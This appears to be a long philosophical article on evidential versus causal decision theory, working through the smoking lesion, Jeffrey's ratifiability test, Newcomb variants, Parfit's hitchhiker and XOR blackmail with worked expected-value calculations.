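| Everyone | 500 | 370 (74%) | 500 | 130 (26%) |

An agent who knows nothing about her tastes uses the bottom row. Smoking has an expected value of $265,800 and refraining $735,200, so she refrains. An agent who knows that she has the taste uses the top row. Her taste is already evidence that she has the lesion, and the probability that she has it is 0.9 whether or not she smokes. Smoking is then worth $109,000 and refraining $108,000, so she smokes.

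She doesn't have to find out whether she has the lesion. The argument requires only that the lesion affect her behavior in no other way. If it also made people light cigarettes absent-mindedly, the two percentages in the top row would differ, and smoking would again be bad news. Eells assumed that a rational agent could disregard such effects. In particular, he thought the common cause would have a negligible effect on how she makes decisions compared with her training and general make-up.

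He also complained that the lesion case asks the agent to choose without knowing her own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares came to agree when they wrote the problem out in full. In their version, smoking is worth $1,000 to people with the lesion and −$1 to everyone else, so an agent who knew how much she valued smoking would know whether she had the lesion. They recommend that philosophers abandon the case.

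Lewis granted that the defence succeeds for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he wanted a decision theory to guide partly rational people as well, who may act on influences other than their beliefs and desires, or misjudge how strong their desires are. Huttegger replies that CDT is demanding too, since few people can weigh every relevant causal hypothesis, and that the theories should be compared for agents able to use them. This is a fair way to compare the theories as ideals, but if the man with the appletini can't tell how badly he wants the drink, EDT may still recommend that he stop at two.

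### Jeffrey's ratifiability test

Jeffrey also thought that his theory gave bad advice in such cases, and in the early 1980s he proposed a repair that does not mention causes. It distinguishes a decision from the act that normally carries it out. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel 1986) presents the test as follows. An option is *ratifiable* if, supposing one has finally decided on it, performing it is at least as desirable as performing any alternative. Jeffrey's new rule was to make ratifiable decisions, or "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

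Jeffrey applied the ratifiability test to a prisoner's dilemma in which both prisoners serve four years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, he goes free and his partner serves ten years. Each is almost sure that the other will choose as he does, so EDT without the test recommends silence, since a silent prisoner can expect about one year instead of four. If a prisoner has decided to confess, his decision is strong evidence that his partner will confess too. Jeffrey assumed that a slip in carrying out the decision would reveal nothing further about the partner. The prisoner can therefore expect about four years if he confesses and about ten if he stays silent, so confessing is ratifiable. If he has instead decided on silence, his partner is almost certainly silent too, and silence is not ratifiable because confessing would set him free.

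By the same reasoning, a decision to smoke already provides any evidence there is about the lesion, so only smoking passes the test. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing passes.

Bas van Fraassen found a variant of the prisoner's dilemma that changed Jeffrey's mind about the rule. In it, whatever might stop one prisoner from carrying out a decision to confess might also stop the other. A prisoner who had decided to confess but then stayed silent would therefore have evidence that his partner was silent too. Even supposing he had decided to confess, he could expect one year in prison if he stayed silent and four if he confessed. Under the rule, silence is then acceptable and confession is not, although Jeffrey remained sure that confessing was right. Sobel considers the variant far-fetched, since something like a stroke or a secret dose of truth serum would have to affect both men. He still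 counts it against the rule because it is possible.

Sobel's own counterexample involves no strange accidents. A woman in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure the vendor has sold out. She believes the word "popcorn" flashes on the screen, too fast for her to notice consciously, when and only when there is some left. She is so suggestible that she will almost certainly go to the lobby if the word flashes and stay in her seat if it doesn't. Her going would therefore be a near-certain sign that there is popcorn, so EDT recommends going. Sobel thinks she should clearly stay, because she is nearly sure there is none.

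Neither act dominates in this case, because going is better if there is popcorn and worse if there isn't. This is a problem for Eells as well. As the woman deliberates and finds herself inclined to go, she grows more confident that there is popcorn. By the end she may learn nothing new from her act, as Eells predicted, but only because she is already nearly certain of the popcorn. Removing the correlation guarantees the act that CDT recommended at the start only when that act is better in every state, as smoking and two-boxing are. *Non-dominance, third person and non-action Newcomb problems, and metatickles* makes the same point against a second argument by Eells, and adds that ideal followers of the two theories would also hope for different things when someone else is acting.

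### Price and the reason for abstaining

A defender of EDT might answer that a woman who goes to the lobby because she is following EDT is not going because of a hidden signal, so her going is not evidence of popcorn. The philosopher Huw Price defended EDT with this kind of argument in 1986 and 1991.

His example, which *Egan and Agents* retells, is about a chocolate lover named Coco who gets migraines. Doctors have discovered that a pre-migraine state makes people eat chocolate and later gives them the headache, and that the chocolate itself doesn't cause it. In the retelling, Coco's probability of being in that state is 0.9 given that he eats chocolate and 0.2 given that he doesn't. A migraine has a utility of −100 for him, and eating the chocolate has a utility of 1. Under naive EDT, the value of eating is therefore −89 and the value of abstaining is −20.

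Price objects to the 0.2. Most people who decline chocolate do so because they don't much want it, which is some evidence that no migraine is on the way. If Coco declines, he will do so to avoid bad news, and this motive explains his abstaining without reference to the pre-migraine state. Under the principle of total evidence, he should use everything he knows, including this motive. He therefore needs the probability that someone who abstained *in order to avoid the news* is in the pre-migraine state, and he has no way to estimate it. Price concludes that Coco should leave the correlation out of his deliberation and eat the chocolate. He adds that someone who regards a choice as free has to assume that it will depend on his beliefs and desires, and so can't also assume that the correlation would hold whatever his reasons were.

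Eells tells the agent to examine her desires for signs of the cause. Price asks her to notice that the act she is considering, if done for her reasons, belongs to a different class from the acts in the statistics.

*Egan and Agents* accepts Price's point about abstaining but not his conclusion. If Coco eats the chocolate, the likely explanation is still that the pre-migraine state made it attractive, so the figure of 0.9 holds. Price has shown only that one of the two probabilities is missing, not that both are irrelevant.

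The argument may also lead to unacceptable conclusions. In a case by Andy Egan, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press it. Most people think he should not press it, since doing so would probably kill him. Yet if Paul may ignore every correlation between his choice and his character, he has as much reason to press as Coco has to eat. *Egan and Agents* replies on Price's behalf that a man who doesn't press won't be killed by the button, whatever his motive, so Paul can estimate his chance of being killed by it if he doesn't press. This reply avoids the result by treating an act's effects differently from its other correlates, which is a large concession to CDT.

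### A predictor who knows more than the agent

Whether self-knowledge removes the correlation in Newcomb's problem depends on what the predictor based its prediction on. If it relied only on the agent's beliefs and desires, or on other traits that she knows about, then she learns nothing more about the prediction from her final choice. In that case the prediction difference is zero, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. People who favor EDT because it recommends taking one box therefore can't accept Eells's argument about smoking without explaining why it doesn't also apply to Newcomb's problem.

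The explanation can apply if the predictor knows something about her that she doesn't. Suppose she knows that she leans towards one box, and that people act as they lean with probability 0.9. The predictor also knows her leaning, and it foresees one in ten departures from such leanings. If she takes one box, it certainly predicted one-boxing. If she takes both, the probability that it predicted one-boxing is 0.9. The prediction difference is 0.1, so EDT recommends one box. Even if the predictor foresaw only one departure in 500, the difference would be 0.002, still twice the threshold. Self-knowledge that is good enough for deciding about a third drink may be far from good enough here.

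Huttegger, who defends a version of Eells's argument, accepts this limit. He says that an agent acts with "integrity" if her choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule that she endorses. An agent who thinks the predictor can detect more about her choice than these reveal must believe that something hidden also influences what she does. He regards this as a special and uncomfortable situation. But it is possible, and a thought experiment could stipulate that, among people with exactly her beliefs and desires, the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever choice they make. She could not then remove the correlation by reflecting on those beliefs and desires.

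In 1982 Skyrms raised a different problem by questioning whether deliberation gets as far as Eells and Jeffrey assumed. In his model the agent becomes more confident that she will take both boxes while that option has the higher evidential value, and less confident while it has the lower. Her choice is most informative when she is undecided, and becomes uninformative as she approaches certainty either way.

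An undecided agent at first favors taking one box, so her probability of two-boxing falls. The prediction difference falls with it until it reaches 0.001, where the two options are worth the same. She stops there because if her probability of two-boxing fell any further, two-boxing would look better and the probability would rise again. For illustration, let x be her probability of two-boxing and let the prediction difference be 4x(1 − x). She then stops at x ≈ 0.00025, almost sure of taking one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She becomes certain of two-boxing only if x starts above about 0.99975.

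Huttegger answers that she has stopped too soon. Her act still carries information about the prediction, so she has more to learn about herself, and if she goes on reflecting, the difference drops below 0.001 and she starts to favour taking both boxes. In his model, which assumes that reflection eventually removes the whole correlation, she always ends up taking both. Khan shows that in Newcomb's problem this result doesn't depend on exactly how self-knowledge grows, but that it does in Death in Damascus, where Death has predicted which of two cities a woman will be in and waits for her there. Under EDT she should stay where she is and save the cost of the journey, while under CDT each city looks worse as soon as she leans towards it. Reflection can't reliably bring the two theories into agreement here. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that in another problem, XOR blackmail, an EDT agent pays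 the blackmailer even with perfect self-knowledge, so reflection doesn't help there at all.

### An agent who is certain what she will do

An agent who knows herself well may be nearly certain of her act before she performs it. Wolfgang Spohn pointed out in 1977 that if she is completely certain, EDT can't evaluate her other options, because probabilities conditional on an act are undefined when the act has probability zero. Someone certain that she will take $1 instead of $100 therefore has no expected utility for taking the $100 to compare with that of taking the $1, so she takes the $1. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a suitably extreme belief can make an EDT agent do anything. They suggest that Eells's and Jeffrey's methods produce two-boxing by driving the probability of one-boxing to zero.

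The usual reply is that nobody should be that certain, because a cosmic ray might strike an agent's brain and change what she does. Yudkowsky and Soares devised a case to test this. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny probability that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, and if she learns that this has happened, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose she believes that she takes the $1 unless a ray strikes. Taking the $100 would then mean that she had been struck, and would be worth $100 − $1,000 = −$900. EDT therefore recommends the $1, and an agent who follows it takes the $1 unless a ray strikes, so her belief is accurate. A CDT agent with the same belief would take the $100 even when no ray strikes, so her belief would be false.

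So a little uncertainty is not enough if all of it comes from cosmic rays. Let c be the probability of a ray, and let e be the probability that she takes the $100 without one, both very small. If she takes the $100, the probability that a ray struck is about c/(c + e), so the option is worth about $100 − $1,000 × c/(c + e). This is more than $1 when e is more than about nine times c. If the probability of a ray is one in a billion, a one in a hundred million chance that she would take the $100 without a ray is enough for EDT to recommend taking it. A defender of EDT can reasonably say that anyone who likes money should have at least that much doubt. But the formula for V(A) does not require this doubt, so the defender needs a further principle about which beliefs a deliberating agent may have.

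### Where the conditional probabilities come from

The lesion case raises the same question about the agent's statistics. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that if everyone followed naive EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking would not correlate with the lesion. The statistics have to come from people who decide in some other way, and the agent must not know this, or she would see that the statistics don't apply to her.

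Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that EDT avoids bad statistics only by borrowing from causal decision theory. If a gene causes both smoking and cancer, as in Fisher's hypothesis, naive EDT still uses the raw figures from a study of smokers. Sophisticated EDT holds fixed any confounders, meaning anything that produces a correlation between act and outcome that isn't due to the act's effects. Vassend sees both Eells's and Jeffrey's methods as forms of causal reasoning. Eells's tickle lies on the causal path from the gene to smoking, so holding it fixed has the same result as holding the gene fixed. Jeffrey's test holds the agent's decision fixed.

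He has a point, because the choice of what to hold fixed matters. Suppose that smoking did cause cancer, but only by leaving tar in the lungs. Someone who held the amount of tar fixed would find no correlation between smoking and cancer, and would wrongly conclude that smoking was safe. She can tell that she should hold the gene fixed but not the tar only if she knows which is a cause of smoking and which is an effect.

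A natural reply is that EDT covers only how to use conditional probabilities, and that how to arrive at them is a matter for a theory of evidence. Vassend gives three answers. First, if EDT and CDT may both use probabilities from any source, nothing distinguishes the theories. Second, people often have no precise probabilities and decide by the inferences that this reply sets aside. Third, a complete theory of rational action should explain why an act is rational as well as identify it. He also describes ordinary situations, with no predictor or common cause, in which the best act is one that won't influence the outcome the agent wants. He argues that EDT cannot represent the reasoning that leads to such an act, even with every confounder held fixed.

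His most serious objection to EDT is that the theories would become indistinguishable. But EDT does restrict the probabilities, which must be the agent's own degrees of belief given everything she knows about causes and about herself. These will often match the probabilities CDT uses, but not if a correlation with no causal basis remains after she takes all that knowledge into account, as it does when a predictor knows more about her than she does.

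Price came to think that the two theories are closer than this. *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price 2011) compares causation with chance. Lewis had held that understanding chance requires understanding how beliefs about it should guide one's confidence. Price proposes that beliefs about causation likewise constrain the conditional probabilities EDT uses, and that this is part of what causation is. If an agent is right to treat her choice as evidence of what is in the box, he would say that causation works strangely there, not that her choice is evidence of the contents without affecting them. He recommends taking one box in the most "supernatural" versions of Newcomb's problem and sides with causal theorists in realistic ones.

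Price expects both sides to object that this is a verbal trick, because calling a relation causal can't make an irrational act rational.

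## Why the theory refuses to pay once the outcome is known, 1978 to 2008

An agent can also lose the correlation by learning what is in the box. Gibbard and Harper considered this possibility in 1978, in a variant quoted in Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018). The agent first takes the contents of the opaque box and learns what they are, then chooses whether to take the thousand dollars as well. In 2006 Gary Drescher proposed a version with two transparent boxes, which Yudkowsky and Soares adopt. The predictor puts a million dollars in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent will leave the thousand behind when she sees that both boxes are full.

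### Seeing the million first

Suppose the agent sees two full boxes. EDT uses her probabilities given everything she knows, and she now knows that the million is there. Its probability is 1 whichever act she supposes herself to perform, so:

- V(one box) = 1 × $1,000,000 = $1,000,000
- V(two boxes) = 1 × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000

If she had seen an empty box, the values would have been $0 and $1,000. EDT therefore recommends taking both boxes whatever she sees, and so does CDT.

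Seeing the full box screens off her act from the prediction. Before she looked, the prediction difference was 0.98 for a predictor with 99% accuracy. Now she knows what the predictor predicted, so the difference is zero. Taking both boxes would still show that the predictor was wrong about her, but it would cost her nothing, because the million is already there.

Greene describes an experiment that would support EDT's advice to take one box when the agent can't see inside and both when she can, though the two recommendations may seem inconsistent. The experiment would compare the average winnings from each act, controlling only for factors that the act is no evidence about. When people can't see inside the box, their choice is evidence about the prediction, so the experiment wouldn't control for the prediction, and those who take one box would win far more on average. Among people who have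 already seen the million, those who take both boxes would get $1,000 more.

An observation has to be extremely reliable to have this effect. Suppose the second box is opaque after all, and a friend who has looked inside says that it is full. The friend's reports are wrong one time in a hundred, whatever the agent goes on to do. If she takes both boxes, her act is as strong a sign that the box is empty as the report is that it is full, so the probability of the million is 0.5. If she takes one box, it is above 0.999. EDT still recommends one box by a wide margin, and it switches to two only if the friend is wrong less than about once in 100,000 times. (A blackmailer's letter can leave the outcome she cares about much more open than that, which is why EDT sometimes pays.)

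According to Yudkowsky and Soares, most people think that someone who sees two full boxes should take both, as EDT and CDT recommend. Greene reports that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius calls people who would leave the thousand behind "insane".

### A ride out of the desert

Many people give the opposite answer in a case that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers her a ride into town, on condition that she withdraws $1,000 there and pays the driver. The driver can't force her to pay once they arrive, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

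Once the agent has reached the town, she knows that she is safe. Her probability of having been rescued is 1 whether or not she pays, so paying is worth $1,000 less than refusing, and according to EDT she should refuse. CDT has the same implication, because paying now would not cause a rescue that has already happened.

If she foresees that she won't pay, she can't honestly promise to. If she promises anyway, the driver detects the lie with probability 0.99 and leaves her behind, so her expected loss is $990,000. An agent who would pay can promise sincerely. If the driver also misjudges one sincere promise in a hundred, that agent's expected loss is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990.

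In the desert, the EDT agent would therefore be very glad to learn that she will pay. But she can't pay until she reaches town. Until then, she can only say that she will pay or find a way to force herself to. A device that compelled her to pay on arrival would be worth up to $979,010 to her in the desert, but she would want to be rid of it once she arrived.

Self-knowledge does not help an EDT agent here. If she sincerely but wrongly believed that she would pay, she would pass the driver's test, ride into town and keep her money.

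### Why people pay the driver but take both boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the hitchhiker's choice in town as equivalent to the choice in front of two full boxes:

| | Two full boxes | Parfit's hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|
| What she has gained | $1,000,000 in the second box | A rescue worth $1,000,000 |
| Why she has it | The predictor expected her to leave $1,000 | The driver expected her to pay $1,000 |
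| What she knows when she chooses | Both boxes are full | She is in town |
| What she can still keep | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The expected amounts match as well. Before she looks, an agent who would take both boxes on seeing the million expects $11,000 if the predictor is 99% accurate. An agent who would leave the thousand on seeing the million, but take it if the second box were empty, expects $990,010. The difference is again $979,010.

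The equivalence depends on assuming that the driver predicts payment. A driver who only detects lies would rescue an agent who sincerely but wrongly believes she will pay, whereas a good predictor would foresee that she would refuse. For an agent who knows what she will do, the two abilities lead to the same result.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest two reasons why some philosophers would nevertheless pay the driver and take both boxes. The first is that people picture a death in the desert when they consider the driver, but money left behind when they consider the boxes. The second is that a hitchhiker who refuses to pay seems to betray someone who saved her life. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that we should put little trust in intuitions that depend so much on how a case is presented, and they recommend giving up the thousand in both cases.

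The moral difference may affect what EDT recommends, though. If breaking her promise would be worse for the agent than losing $1,000, paying has the higher utility even in town, so EDT recommends it. Someone who thinks she should pay out of gratitude or honesty is therefore not disagreeing with EDT. To test the theory, one has to imagine that she cares only about her own life and money, perhaps because the driver is a machine with no use for the thousand dollars. It is then much less obvious that she should pay, so the usual reaction to the story is weak evidence against EDT.

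### Paying a dollar not to look

The transparent boxes also raise a problem about information, because EDT can recommend paying to avoid free evidence before deciding. Free information usually helps someone who has a decision to make, and at worst she can ignore it. In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, a paper about agents with imprecise beliefs, Bradley and Steele (2015) describe as compelling the position that it is irrational to pay to avoid such evidence before deciding.

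Isaacs and Levinstein give an example called Optional Newcomb. The experimenters are about to show the agent what is in the opaque second box, but she can pay them $1 not to. She then chooses one box or both. The predictor has reliably foreseen both whether she will pay and what she will take, and it has put the million in the second box only if it expected her to take one box. She knows that she will follow EDT throughout.

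The agent first works out what she will choose later. She will take both boxes if she looks, whether or not she sees the million, and only one if she doesn't look. With a 99% accurate predictor, looking is therefore worth $11,000, the same as two-boxing in the original problem, and paying $1 not to look is worth $990,000 − $1 = $989,999.

She therefore pays the dollar, and she would pay up to $979,000. At 60% accuracy she would still pay up to $199,000. A CDT agent would pay nothing. She takes both boxes whether or not she has looked, and the contents are already settled, so paying would only lose her the dollar.

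The usual argument that information can't hurt assumes that an agent's chance of learning a given fact doesn't depend on what she would do after learning it. This assumption fails in Optional Newcomb, because anyone who would take both boxes on seeing the million is very unlikely to see it.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Skyrms (1982) and Arntzenius (2008) both described agents who expect to suffer from learning more. Arntzenius's paper, *No Regrets*, which he circulated in 2007, proposed that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. He called this Piaf's maxim, after Edith Piaf's song about regretting nothing, and developed it into a principle called Desire Reflection. He argued that EDT violates the principle and that standard CDT does not. In Newcomb's problem, for example, EDT ranks one-boxing $979,000 above two-boxing before the agent knows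 what is in the second box. But she knows that once she finds out, whatever she finds, she will rank two-boxing $1,000 higher. CDT ranks two-boxing $1,000 higher both before and after. Arntzenius still found CDT unsatisfactory and devised a new theory.

Greene cites a related rule from Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve. If someone lacks information but can infer that she would regard one option as best whatever that information turned out to be, she should choose that option now. The rule generalizes the argument about the friend behind the transparent box. EDT breaks the rule whenever it recommends taking only one box.

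Isaacs and Levinstein explain that the agent in Optional Newcomb pays to stop herself from later choosing an act that she now regards as worse, so an evidential theorist can reply that she isn't paying for ignorance as such. She would rather keep her dollar, look in the box and be committed to taking only the second one, but she doesn't have that option. Isaacs and Levinstein think this example is less damaging to EDT than their own case of the captive who pays to rig a light, because nothing the captive does later depends on the light. For discussion of cases similar to Optional Newcomb, they refer to Ahmed and Price (2011), *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*.

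The reply makes the payment understandable, since people do something similar when they leave their bank cards at home before visiting a casino. But the gambler expects to be tempted into a mistake, while the agent in Optional Newcomb expects to reason well, with the same theory and values she has now and one more true belief. EDT therefore recommends that she guard against her own later use of EDT with better information.

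CDT also has a conflict of this kind, though in different circumstances. If a CDT agent hears about Newcomb's problem before the predictor has examined her, she will pay to bind herself to taking one box, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill it. In the desert, she would buy the device that forces her to pay. Theories that evaluate whole policies avoid the conflict by having her pay in town.

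### Whether refusing is a mistake

A critic may say that the hitchhiker, once in town, gives too little weight to why she was rescued. She reasons that she is safe and so has nothing to pay for, but she is safe only because the driver expected her to pay. Fatalists make a similar mistake when they ignore how a known outcome comes about.

In *Decision and foreknowledge* (2022), Gallow distinguishes good from fatalistic ways of reasoning from a known outcome. He defends CDT, and his subject is *foreknowledge*, meaning knowledge of the future caused by future events, as when an oracle sees what will happen and reports it. The hitchhiker knows of her rescue in the ordinary way, because it has already happened. But she and the person who consults an oracle both have to decide how to use their knowledge of an outcome.

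In one of his cases, a woman may pay $50 for a bet that returns $150 if a fair coin lands heads. On average, the bet gains her $25. Before she decides, an oracle tells her that the coin will land tails. She should refuse, even if the objective chance of heads is still one half, because she knows that she would lose and that betting cannot influence the coin.

In another case, a pauper must go into battle tomorrow and could spend his life's savings on armor. His chance of surviving is 10% without armor and 90% with it. The oracle tells him that he will survive. Suppose survival is worth 10 to him and his savings are worth 1. If he trusts the oracle completely, his probability of surviving is 1 whether or not he buys the armor. The expected value is then 10 if he buys it and 11 if he doesn't, so according to EDT, he should keep his money.

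Gallow thinks this reasoning confuses "I will survive" with "I will survive whatever I do". If the pauper buys the armor, it very probably saves his life, since he would have had a 90% chance of dying without it. If he doesn't buy it, he survives anyway, and the armor would have been a waste. CDT therefore recommends buying if he is more than 20% confident that he will buy, and not buying if he is less confident. Gallow considers it a flaw that CDT's recommendation depends on the pauper's prediction of his own choice, but thinks CDT is right about what the armor would do in each case.

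EDT gives the same kind of advice to the gambler and the pauper. Each knows the outcome, so EDT compares only the stake on the bet or the price of the armor. An evidential theorist can defend the advice to the pauper with the familiar argument that everyone with a true promise of survival survives, and those who skip the armor keep their savings. But the advice holds only if the pauper trusts the oracle almost completely. If the oracle were wrong 2% of the time, the pauper's probability of surviving without armor would fall to about 0.84, and EDT would recommend buying it, by 9.98 to 9.45.

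For Gallow's purposes, the hitchhiker's rescue is like the coin toss because refusing to pay would not put her back in the desert. Going without armor, however, could get the pauper killed. On a causal view, refusing in town is therefore correct. EDT also recommends refusing, even though its way of using a known outcome may mislead the pauper.

The evidential theorist can't adopt Gallow's reasons for refusing to pay. To find out whether an act would achieve anything, he recommends imagining a better-informed observer. In his example, two boxes each contain $100 if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take the left one, and $10 if it foresaw that she would take the right. EDT values taking the left box at $90 more than taking the right, so she would pay nearly $90 to take it. A friend who can see into the boxes would think she was wasting her money. The same observer would see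 no point in paying the driver, but would also recommend taking both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. The evidential theorist needs a different reason for refusing in town, which is that she already knows about the rescue, so paying would not be good news about anything.

The hitchhiker can rely on her knowledge that she is in town while she decides whether to pay. Gallow grants that some knowledge can't be taken for granted in deliberation. If an oracle tells a woman that she will take $1 when she could have $100, she should take the $100 anyway. If she did, the oracle would have said something else or been wrong, so she would not have known that she was going to take the $1. An evidential theorist could borrow this rule for agents who are certain what they will do. But the rule gives the hitchhiker no reason to pay, because if she decides to refuse, she still has every reason to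 believe that she is in town and learns only that the driver misjudged her.

That answer assumes that the driver can make a mistake. If the agent were certain that the driver never errs, then once in town she would be certain that she was going to pay. Refusing would have probability zero, and EDT as Yudkowsky and Soares formulate it ignores such acts, so she would pay. Under Gallow's rule, she should instead take refusal seriously, as a possibility in which she was wrong about the driver, and she would then keep her $1,000.

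## Why the theory pays blackmailers, 2014 to 2018

The hitchhiker refuses to pay because she already knows she is safe. But an EDT agent who receives a letter from a skilled predictor may not know whether something terrible has happened, and once she has the letter, paying the sender would be strong evidence that it hasn't. EDT then recommends paying, although the money doesn't protect her from anything. EDT also recommends paying an ordinary blackmailer when the payment would stop the threatened harm, and CDT agrees in that case. Critics of EDT have used both kinds of example, but only the agent who answers the letter pays just for evidence that nothing terrible has happened.

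### A message about a scandal

The letter was originally a message to an AI system, in a counterexample to EDT called *evidential blackmail*. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) presented it in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI systems. They wanted a definition of a good decision that the designers of such systems could rely on, and argued that neither EDT nor CDT supplies one. In the counterexample, an AI system invests in the stock market, and rumors are circulating about the head of a company in which it has invested. The system assigns a probability of 0.4% to a scandal that would force him out and cost the system $150 million.

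A researcher who is known for honesty has the system's source code and can predict perfectly how it would respond to a message. The researcher also finds out whether there is a scandal, which the system can't do. The researcher sends the message in two situations only:

- there is no scandal, and the system would pay $100 million on receiving the message
- there is a scandal, and the system would refuse to pay

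The message explains this procedure and asks for the $100 million, but doesn't reveal whether there is a scandal.

Suppose the message arrives. If the system pays, there is no scandal, and it loses only the $100 million payment. If it refuses, there is a scandal, and it loses $150 million. EDT therefore recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing, because paying does not affect whether there is a scandal.

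The scandal alone, a 0.4% chance of losing $150 million, is an expected loss of only $600,000. But a system that would pay receives the message whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time, so its expected loss is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million. A system that would refuse has an expected loss of $600,000.

This example only works with a nearly perfect predictor because the demand is so large, at two-thirds of what the scandal would cost. EDT therefore recommends paying only if the probability of a scandal is at least about 67 percentage points lower given payment than given refusal. If the prior probability of a scandal is 0.4%, the predictor must be right about 99.8% of the time for refusal to be strong enough evidence of one.

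### Termites

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) use a version with a smaller demand, as do Yudkowsky and Soares. A woman has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumor is true and predicts whether she would pay if she received a letter asking for $1,000. In the letter, the predictor tells her that exactly one of these is true: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and will not pay. The predictor sends the letter only if this claim is true. The problem is called *XOR blackmail* because XOR is short for "exclusive or", the logical term for "one or the other but not both".

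There are four combinations of termites and disposition:

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter; she loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter; she loses $1,000,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |

Suppose 1,000 homeowners would pay and 1,000 would refuse, and a tenth of the houses in each group have termites. The predictor writes to the 900 payers whose houses have no termites and the 100 refusers whose houses do. Termites are equally common in both groups, so willingness to pay is no evidence about termites among homeowners in general, but it is perfect evidence among those who receive a letter, because all the refusers' houses have termites and none of the payers' do.

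Learning that the letter has arrived creates this correlation. The state of the house and the owner's disposition are unrelated, but together they determine whether a letter arrives, so someone who knows that it has arrived can infer either fact from the other. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, looking into the box removed the correlation between the agent's act and what she cared about.

Once she has a letter from a perfect predictor, the values under EDT are:

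- V(pay) = −$1,000
- V(refuse) = −$1,000,000

She therefore pays. Under CDT, the probability of termites is the same for both acts, so paying is worth $1,000 less than refusing.

Soares and Levinstein chose this case over the smoking lesion because the woman can know her own desires perfectly, and because Eells's reply about self-knowledge does not keep her from paying. Yudkowsky and Soares add that paying also passes Jeffrey's ratifiability test, since even if she has finally decided to pay, refusing would still mean that she had termites. The only way to stop her is to make her certain that she will refuse, so that EDT can no longer evaluate paying. Yudkowsky and Soares, following the philosopher James Joyce, object that a theory of rational choice shouldn't need somebody else to work out the best act and convince the agent that she will choose it.

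Much of the case against EDT rests on XOR blackmail. MIRI's *New paper* (2017), which announced Soares and Levinstein's work, reports that EDT succeeds in Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma with a twin and several variants of Death in Damascus, but fails in XOR blackmail. The abstract of the conference paper called the counterexamples to EDT and CDT fatal. Levinstein and Soares dropped that word from the abstract of the *Journal of Philosophy* version, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020).

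The name is a little misleading, because the predictor makes no threat and won't harm anyone who refuses. In a note on the problem signed EY, Yudkowsky objects that this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. In his wording of the letter, the predictor adds that any termites were already there.

### A sender who makes mistakes

Yudkowsky and Soares assume for simplicity that the predictor is never wrong, and call the fallible case a trivial exercise. It is worth working through, because it shows how much the agent's payment has to indicate before EDT recommends it. (The letter now has to describe what the sender predicted, since an honest sender can't vouch for what she will actually do.)

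Let t be her probability of termites before any letter arrives. Let a be the probability that the sender predicts payment if she would pay, and b the probability that the sender predicts refusal if she would refuse.

Suppose she would pay. She gets a letter if she has termites and the sender wrongly expects a refusal, which has probability t(1 − a). She also gets one if she has no termites and the sender rightly expects payment, which has probability (1 − t)a. Dividing the first of these by their total gives:

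P(termites | letter and pays) = t(1 − a) / [t(1 − a) + (1 − t)a]

If she would refuse, she gets a letter with termites when the sender is right about her, and without termites when the sender is wrong:

P(termites | letter and refuses) = tb / [tb + (1 − t)(1 − b)]

EDT recommends paying when

[P(termites | letter and refuses) − P(termites | letter and pays)] × $1,000,000 > $1,000

If t = 0.1 and a = b = 0.9, the probability of termites is 0.01/0.82, or about 1.2%, if she pays, and 0.09/0.18 = 50% if she refuses. Paying is worth about −$13,200 and refusing −$500,000, so EDT recommends paying. She would pay up to about $488,000.

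The most that she would pay falls quickly as the sender becomes less accurate. These figures keep t at 0.1:

| Accuracy on both acts | Termites if she pays | Termites if she refuses | Most she would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | $1,000,000 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 91.7% | $915,500 |
| 90% | 1.2% | 50% | $487,800 |
| 60% | 6.9% | 14.3% | $73,900 |
| 51% | 9.6% | 10.4% | $7,200 |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | $0 |

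In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an edited exchange with an anonymous correspondent, Soares says that the problem works with a 99% accurate predictor, and probably even with a 51% accurate one, if termites cost enough more than the payment. The table supports this, since the break-even accuracy for a $1,000 demand is about 50.14%, not much higher than in Newcomb's problem. Soares is right to say "probably", because the answer also depends on the initial probability of termites. If that were below about 1.3%, a sender with 51% accuracy could not get $1,000 out of an EDT agent.

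The two probabilities of termites are equal when a + b = 1, that is, when the prediction difference is zero. As in Newcomb's problem, this happens if the sender knows nothing about her or relied only on traits she knows she has. So Yudkowsky and Soares are right that self-knowledge doesn't stop her from paying a perfect predictor, who foresees the act itself, but it might stop her from paying one who predicts only from her character.

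Before any letter arrives, however, refusers have the lower expected loss. With a perfect predictor and t = 0.1, everyone expects to lose 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000 to termites. Refusers expect to lose nothing more. Payers receive a letter 90% of the time and pay $1,000 each time, so they expect to lose $100,900. If the sender is 90% accurate, payers receive a letter 82% of the time and expect to lose $100,820. At every accuracy, the payers' extra loss is $1,000 multiplied by their chance of getting a letter, because paying doesn't make termites any less likely.

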